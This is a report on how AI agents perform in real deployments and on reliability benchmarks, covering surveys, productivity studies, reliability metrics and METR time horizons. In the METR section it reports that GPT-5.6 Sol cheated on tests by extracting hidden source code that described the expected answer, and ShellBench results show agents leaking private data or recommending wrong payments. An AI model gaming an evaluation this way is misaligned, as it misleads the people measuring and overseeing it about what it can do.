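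Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. For example, an agent that investigates faults in a running service writes a report for engineers but cannot change the service. Agents with write access often work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and automatic rules check their changes before they reach the real system. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before customers see them. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, and it does so inside a sandbox with rigorous automatic tests.

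The models are usually standard products. Fourteen teams used them without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training for each new version. Switching to a better model can still cause problems, because prompts and tests are fitted to how a particular version behaves. Some teams keep an old model running beside the new one because an upgrade would break their agent.

Two-thirds of practitioners accept response times of minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said that agents this slow still finish about ten times faster than people doing the same work. The teams made this comparison themselves, and only 39% of surveyed practitioners had compared their agent with existing software or human staff.

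Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments, and they found many participants through their own professional networks and at events about agents. The interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas. The 68% figure is so better evidence of how competent teams work than of how all agents run. The answers date from April to November 2025, and stronger models have come out since, so teams may now let agents take more steps. The restriction to read-only access is likely to last longer, because breaking a live service does no less harm when the model is better.

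### Why software came first

Coding is the clearest case of agents in regular use. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large firms were scaling coding agents, and 32% of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with such tools.

The main reason is that code is quick and easy to test. Programmers already write automatic checks for their code, so an agent can make a change, run the checks and try again within minutes. Developers can use the same checks to grade a model's work when they train it by reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as rare in this respect. The team with the insurance agent learns of an error only later, when someone loses money or a patient waits too long for approval.

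Programmers also save their work as commits, bundles of related changes with a short description, and can reverse any of them. This makes it far less risky to let an agent edit a software project than to let it write to a customer. A change doesn't go live until someone merges it into the main version and releases it, so people have at least two chances to stop it.

Software projects also have unusually complete records, and few offices keep anything similar. A project on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, contains the code, the history of every change and often the discussion of what still needs doing. An agent that reads all this has much of the information a new colleague would have.

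Other work shares some of these advantages. Staff can check a password reset at once, and a search through company documents changes nothing. This may be why IT and knowledge management lead McKinsey's list of functions. Manufacturing, at the bottom, has few easy tests and many irreversible changes. If these advantages explain the ranking, agents' success with code is weak evidence of how soon they will take over work without them.

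### From code to finished software

Software development also offers the best measurement of what happens after an agent finishes its work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's internal usage data. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common.

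They looked at autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, at interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, and at autonomous agents, which take a task and return with a result. For each, they estimated the change in a developer's output at successive stages, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
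| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases (finished versions) | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding up each row gives the study's headline results of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Comparing these figures slightly overstates the drop from commits to releases, because the 180% includes autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't. These agents can't publish a release directly, so the economists report no effect on releases for them. Without autonomous agents, the increase still falls steeply, from about 140% for commits to 30% for releases.

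Developers may take up a new tool just when they are about to work harder. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting rise in commits. Users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a rise of 23%, though Docker may have caused some of it. Subtracting the full 23% still leaves most of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

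They favour the explanation that people still do part of the work at every stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of the previous stage and the human effort that finishes it. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are used in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and 0.25 is close to that.

If AI multiplies the amount of code by *x* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the study's estimates imply that the next stage's output grows by a factor of 1/∛(0.75/*x*³ + 0.25). Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *x* is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files. The measured rise was 51%. However large *x* became, the formula would give at most 59% more files. Interactive agents raised the number of files by 187%, well above that limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to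 agents also doing some of the work at later stages. The work left to humans, including reviewing all that code, still held back releases.

The economists also counted new programs in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, has not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations now do this instead of buying software, so the data may miss some of the benefit.

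### Effects on profit

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added something to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% in the previous edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Agents spread at large firms over the same period, but the figures don't show whether the extra agents added to profit, because they cover AI in general.

The survey is too imprecise to support that. Large firms make up 36% of respondents, so a 13-point rise among them is less than 5 points of the whole sample. Even if half of the firms behind that rise had begun to profit from AI, the overall share would have risen by only two or three points, and the margin of error on the change is about three points for two random samples of this size. Respondents also judge the effect on profit themselves, and few companies can cleanly separate AI's contribution from everything else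 that affected profit that year.

Most firms in other surveys also report little benefit so far. In the NBER study, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025, a period mostly before agents. The accounting firm PwC found that 56% of chief executives had seen no significant financial benefit, according to ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*. Yet 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, which fits the "gen AI paradox".

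Only 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits the argument that firms have to reorganise before they gain from AI, but the group is only 92 respondents, and a firm that already profits from AI has more reason and more money to redesign.

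About 20% of respondents said running costs, a newer obstacle, had limited their organisation's use of AI, because agents and reasoning models use so many tokens that falling prices per token don't offset the increased usage.

Jobs have changed less than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said it had.

### Gartner's forecasts of cancelled projects

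In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak control of risks. Gartner did not publish a method for this figure. The announcement included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but it asked about their organisations' investment in agents, not about cancellations. Gartner also gave no cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, so it is hard to tell whether 40% would be unusual.

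The forecast has a year left to run, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the original announcement, told ITPro for *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) that companies were increasingly interested in moving agents into production, but that projects without tangible value would be hard to sustain. ITPro describes companies trimming, pausing or quietly dropping some projects, but doesn't say how many.

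A later Gartner survey suggests that cancellations may be a poor measure of failure. Between May and July 2026, the firm asked 2,002 technology executives about AI of all kinds. Only 13% reported significant value so far, and Gartner estimates that a given use of AI has a one in five chance of success, according to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026). Only 31% had rules for when to stop a pilot, and 17% had rules for when to abandon a project already in use. Companies without such rules can keep a useless agent running for years, so fewer than 40% of projects might be cancelled even if most fail.

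Another forecast, from Gartner (2025), was that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. Companies may have access to these agents without ever switching them on. Gartner also warned of "agent washing", in which suppliers rebrand chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

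## Reliability as distinct from capability

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) measure capability instead, because they report an average success rate. Suppose two agents each process 100 invoices a week and get 90 right. Every week, one fails on the ten from customers who pay in foreign currency. The other fails on a different ten each week, and nobody can tell in advance which. Most benchmarks would score both at 90%, but a firm using the first agent can give the foreign-currency invoices to a clerk, while a firm using the second has to check all 100.

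This definition follows Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turns it into twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models. All six researchers are at Princeton University, and two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, argue more broadly that AI will spread slowly. A finding that agents remain unreliable suits that argument, which is a reason to look closely at how the group measured reliability.

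### From engineering to agents

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition works for a pump because everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, how many hours a day the pump runs and how hot the room may get. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify these things for an agent. If an invoice agent sends the right reminder after opening a file it had no permission to read, it isn't obvious whether the run failed. It is also impossible to list in advance every email and web page the agent will encounter.

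So instead of estimating a probability of failure, they looked for what the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, railways and other industries have in common. They found four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
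- **Predictability:** its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- **Safety:** it rarely breaks rules, and the damage is small when it does.

"Safety" here covers only the consequences of mistakes in ordinary work. It excludes deliberate attacks on the agent and the larger question of whether a model's goals match its user's.

Buyers can use the twelve metrics to compare agents today, but not to get an expected failure rate, which buyers of machinery take for granted. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A firm can't use the metrics to predict how many wrong invoices an agent will produce in a year, because they measure behaviour on a fixed set of test tasks, and the firm's own invoices will differ from those.

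### The twelve metrics

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Four of the metrics measure consistency. To find *outcome consistency*, a tester runs each task several times, calculates *p*, the share of attempts that succeeded, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in four of five attempts scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that it solves in three of five scores 0.04. A task that it always or never solves scores 1. An agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves each of the ten in three of five attempts scores 0.04, although both have 60% accuracy. Because an agent that fails every task also scores 1, the metric means little without the accuracy figure.

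Two metrics compare an agent's actions across runs of the same task. *Distributional trajectory consistency* compares how often each kind of action occurs. *Sequential trajectory consistency* compares the order of the actions by counting the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run into another. For example, an invoice agent might look up each address just before writing to the customer in one run, and look up all the addresses first in another. The two runs would then contain the same mix of actions in a different order. An auditor who has to reconstruct what happened would prefer a fixed order.

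*Resource consistency* covers cost, time and the number of calls. For each of these, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The tester then averages these ratios and raises e to the negative of that average to get the score. If the standard deviation is half the mean for all three, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

All three robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. The changes are tool timeouts and errors for *fault robustness*, renamed fields and new date formats for *environment robustness*, and reworded instructions with the same meaning for *prompt robustness*. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does a weak agent that drops from 20% to 15%, because the score is a ratio.

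To measure predictability, the tester has the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. *Calibration* measures how closely that confidence matches the agent's success rate. The tester groups runs by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of successes, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. *Discrimination* is the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence rating than a failed one. The *Brier score* combines the two as 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

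An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help its owner decide which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An equally accurate agent that reported 95% confidence when it was right and 30% when it was wrong would score 0.97, and its owner would know to check the low-confidence answers.

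The remaining two metrics concern safety. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity. *Harm severity* looks only at the tasks with a violation. Each gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. The overall safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation).

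If an agent breaks a rule in a tenth of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 0.95.

Rabanser and colleagues also compute an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. The equal weights are a judgement call, and the researchers advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their own application. For example, consistency matters less to someone who uses an agent to brainstorm product names, since they don't want the same list every time.

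### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Princeton group tested each model on two benchmarks. The part of GAIA used here has 165 questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and has to leave the booking database in the correct state. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

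Every model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Some variation remains even at zero, for example because servers round numbers slightly differently under different loads. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, they changed data formats and injected faults into tool calls. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

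Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, and they differed greatly between dimensions:

| Dimension | Change in newer models | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement | Models often fail tasks that they can solve; costs vary widely between runs, especially on GAIA |
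| Robustness | Faults and new formats cause little trouble for most models | Rewording still lowers some models' accuracy, mostly on GAIA |
| Predictability | Calibration clearly better, especially in Claude models | Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA |
| Safety | Far fewer rule violations on τ-bench | Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, newer models are better calibrated than older ones, in that they estimate their overall success rate more accurately, but they are no better at identifying which answers are wrong.

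Models cope with broken tools but have trouble with rephrased requests, probably in part because the tool faults were mild. According to the pseudocode in the paper, each call has a 20% chance of triggering a fault, but the testing software then tries to recover up to three times, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. In a run of ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one error. Rewording, by contrast, affects every run in which it is tested. The finding about data formats is more reliable because those changes are present throughout a run, though Rabanser and colleagues say their tests cover only some of the changes that agents meet in real use.

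The difference between the two benchmarks is a better clue to how rewording affects agents. On τ-bench only a few sequences of actions are valid, so an agent that slightly misreads a request still tends to end up on the right path. On GAIA a small misreading can lead it to an entirely different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. An agent that passes its tests inside a tightly designed customer-service system may therefore be much more fragile on open-ended research.

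The finding that consistency barely improved also calls for some caution. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Five of the six in the study came out in 2025 or 2026, so this may have hidden some progress. With only five attempts at each task, an agent with an exactly even chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 for outcome consistency, when it should score 0. There were only 26 airline tasks, so the result on a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers also tried only one harness on each benchmark. An early preprint of the paper contained a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation, so older summaries may give wrong figures.

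### Repeated attempts at everyday tasks

ShellBench, the comparison of models and harnesses by Koc and colleagues, covers newer models and far more runs. Its tasks are based on over ten million requests people made to personal AI assistants. A typical task comes with 188 files, some outdated or irrelevant. Each model tried every task in every harness, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One pairing of model and harness didn't work, which left 53,100 runs, all from November 2026.

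An agent's success over repeated attempts can be measured in three ways. *Pass@1* is the share of single attempts that succeed. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all *k*. Pass^k became known through its use in τ-bench in 2024. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent several times, test the results and keep the best, while pass^k suits a firm whose customers each get one attempt.

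OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the top-scoring model, succeeded on 62.5% of single attempts (pass@1). In sets of three attempts, it succeeded at least once 75.1% of the time (pass@3) and all three times 48.8% of the time (pass^3). Across all models and harnesses, the figures were 44.4%, 61.2% and 28.2%.

These numbers also reveal how the failures are spread. If Astra had a 62.5% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would solve a task at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.375³, or 94.7%. It would succeed all three times with probability 0.625³, or 24.4%. The real figures are far from both. The three published rates also fix how often Astra succeeded exactly once or twice:

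| Successes in three attempts | If every attempt had a 62.5% chance | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Nearly three-quarters of Astra's sets were all successes or all failures, so some tasks must be much easier for it than others. A mixture of just two kinds of task comes close to the real pattern. If Astra always solved half the tasks and solved each of the others a quarter of the time, its pass@1 would be 62.5%, its pass@3 about 79% and its pass^3 about 51%. The true mixture is surely more varied. Differences between harnesses and effort levels also add a little variation, but Astra's pass rate must have varied much more between tasks than it did between harnesses or effort levels.

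This is more encouraging for a firm than the pass rate alone, because an agent that nearly always succeeds on some tasks can take those over once repeated trials on the firm's own work have identified them. The hardest cases are the 26% of sets with mixed results, because a single successful trial on such a task would mislead the firm. Making three attempts at a task raises the chance of a success only from 62.5% to 75.1%, and someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. Retrying also can't undo mistakes such as emailing the wrong customer.

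### Correct work that breaks a rule

About half the grading criteria in ShellBench concern safety. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time for a clinic appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply to the clinic. An attempt passes only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion.

The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of runs. Astra had the lowest failure rate, 9.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the highest, 24.4%. The choice of harness made little difference. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed on safety, and a benchmark that graded only the result would have passed them all.

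These failures vary widely in seriousness. In a task about freight charges, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which would cost a real business money. Among the tasks that Koc and colleagues plan to publish, the criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school. Nearly 80% of submissions failed it, but a submission that omits the school run also fails. Omissions count as failures under six of the ten criteria that agents failed most often in this group, so the safety figures partly measure whether an answer is complete. ShellBench also does not weight failures by harm, so a leaked calendar entry counts as much as a duplicate payment.

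Rabanser and colleagues grade severity, but their scale is lenient. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions label scores of 6 to 8 as "high", a range that includes errors such as exposing personal data. The metric then gives those errors the medium weight of 0.5. This may help explain why harm severity looked mild for nearly all the models.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

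An agent might be inconsistent because of its tools, its harness or the model itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, tests the model alone. Each of 18 models received 544 short prompts that most people can answer easily, and had to answer each in a single turn with no tools. In one, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front had no steam rising from them.

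The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the benchmark can measure consistency between similar questions as well as between repeated runs. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but averaged only 85.8% on consistent success within a family, with the best at 92.4%. All five had a perfect score for solving each family at least once, showing that they had the ability but did not apply it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the scores for solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

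Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. An agent needs the same perception to read scanned invoices or find buttons on a screen.

The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because the prompt at the head of each family was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers found the failure surprising. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, so more failures of this kind are likely to turn up. The benchmark provides good evidence that a model can be nearly perfect on average and still be inconsistent, but it is not a reliable guide to how often an ordinary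 user will notice.

### Errors in the grading

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the decision. The request asked for "the exact files", so these attempts did fail to follow instructions. Still, most people planning a dinner would be happy with the answer, and ShellBench gave it the same grade as recommending a closed restaurant.

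Koc and colleagues tested how much such rules matter by regrading the runs without the criteria on sources and out-of-date information. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. No model moved more than one place in the ranking. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, and the best model fails more than a third of everyday tasks only under ShellBench's strict rules.

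The grader can be wrong as well. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the submissions in 90 of the 100 tasks, although it was also a contestant and finished third. Human annotators regraded a sample of its decisions on single criteria without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it in 250 of 278 cases (90%). Sol had passed 12 of the 76 cases that the humans failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed. On safety criteria, the humans confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so the reported share of unsafe runs may be too high, though 17 cases is a very small sample. No human graded a whole submission, and the comparison didn't test whether Sol favours its own work.

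Mistakes by the judge particularly distort measures of consistency. If an agent did a task correctly every time but the judge wrongly failed 5% of its submissions, the agent's pass^3 would be 0.95³, or about 86%, and it would look inconsistent solely because of the judge's errors. In a separate check, the ShellBench team had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

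The Princeton study is less exposed to this problem. On τ-bench, software compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and on GAIA it compares a short answer with the key. Rabanser and colleagues used a judge only for the safety metrics, so inconsistent judging can't explain the low outcome consistency they found. An answer key can also be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way each time. When the researchers put the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks back in, calibration worsened most. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its solution is marked wrong.

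### Whether better models will settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising capability is enough to ensure reliability only at the limit, where an agent never fails. Such an agent would be perfectly consistent, and it could report 100% confidence every time and be right. Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. Short of that limit, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to whoever deploys them.

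For consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply allows, because high accuracy forces consistency up well before the limit. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. ShellBench points the same way:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Runs that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
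| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

Ranking the twelve models by pass^3 gives almost the same order as ranking them by pass@1. Only models next to each other in the ranking swap places, such as Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5, and some of those swaps could be due to chance. The better models also succeed more consistently across three attempts. Astra's pass^3 is 78% of its pass@1, and Luna's is 45%.

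Safety follows capability less closely. Gemini 4 Carbon passes nearly as many tasks as the three leaders, but it fails a safety criterion about twice as often as Astra. Some of those failures came from runs that produced no files and so failed every criterion. Without those runs, its rate is still 15.8%, against 9.1% for Astra. Predictability doesn't simply follow capability either, since discrimination on GAIA stagnated while accuracy rose. A developer who worked only on raising the pass rate could expect the agent to become more consistent, but would have much less reason to expect it to keep to the rules or identify which of its answers are wrong.

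How much reliability an agent needs depends on who reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their inconsistency, because a programmer reads a suggestion before accepting it. This arrangement is worthwhile only as long as checking takes less effort than doing the work. An agent that writes reminders correctly nine times in ten could be useful to a clerk who reads each one before it goes out, but a liability to a firm that lets it send them overnight without review.

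## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks. If a task has *N* necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p^N*. At *p* = 0.99, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, just under half of 69-step tasks, and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 100-step tasks 90% of the time, it would need *p* of about 0.999, or a tenth as many errors per step. This may be one reason most of the practitioners Pan and colleagues surveyed have a person intervene before the tenth step.

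The formula applies only when one wrong step ruins the whole task. If an agent writes 100 separate invoices and gets each right with probability 0.99, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. But usually only one or two are wrong, and the other customers get correct invoices. The errors matter more if the firm adds up the same 100 invoices for a tax return, because one wrong invoice makes the total wrong.

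### Two assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that steps are independent, meaning that the result of one step doesn't help predict the results of others. In practice, errors cluster. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve tidy accounts, where it makes no mistakes, and half involve messy ones, where it gets 98% of steps right. Its average is still 99% per step. Over 100 steps, it completes all of the tidy tasks and 13% of the messy ones, or 57% overall. Because errors cluster, the formula's estimate of 37% is too low for the average and far too high for the messy accounts.

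Errors also lead to further errors. For example, an agent that has misread a due date will go on using the wrong date. Under the strict formula, the task has already failed at the first error, so later errors affect only how much damage is done and how hard it is to repair.

The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they matter, its chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, the chance of success drops below one half at 693 steps instead of 69, so repairing nine errors in ten lets the agent go about ten times as far. Some errors can't be repaired, such as a reminder that has already gone to the wrong customer.

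### METR's time horizons

Few real tasks come with a list of their necessary steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length matters because agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

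In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that simulates financial trades takes eight hours. The researchers paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and measured each of those tasks' length by the average time of the successful attempts. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times.

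For each agent, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Fitting the curve gives the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and would complete about a fifth of eight-hour tasks.

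A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results. The people METR timed were also new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" might therefore take an experienced employee 20 minutes.

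The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. In the original study, the 80% horizon grew at about the same rate as the 50% horizon but was four to six times shorter.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

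In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR published the first figure as a minimum because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the set were that long.

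To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent solves most of the hardest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but set no firm upper limit on it. This problem began before Mythos Preview. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Because there are so few long tasks, a couple of faulty ones can also change the estimate a lot.

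METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what the model can do.

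In November 2026 METR published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the evaluations add tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

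The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Such an error wouldn't change the growth rate, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor.

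Horizons measured on METR's tasks may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues this using figures that AI companies have published about their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of less than four hours, months after Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, which is unusual in real work.

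### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. Ord suggested that this rate is constant for each minute the work would take a human. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% horizon.

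This is the *p^N* formula with very small steps. If the hazard rate is *λ*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is e^(−*λt*). The horizon at success rate *q* is the length at which this equals *q*, which is −ln *q*/*λ*. Dividing one horizon by another removes *λ*, so the ratios are the same for every agent:

- The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon.
- The 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon.

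The 69 in the second ratio also appears in the example at the start. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing them all falls to one half after 69 steps.

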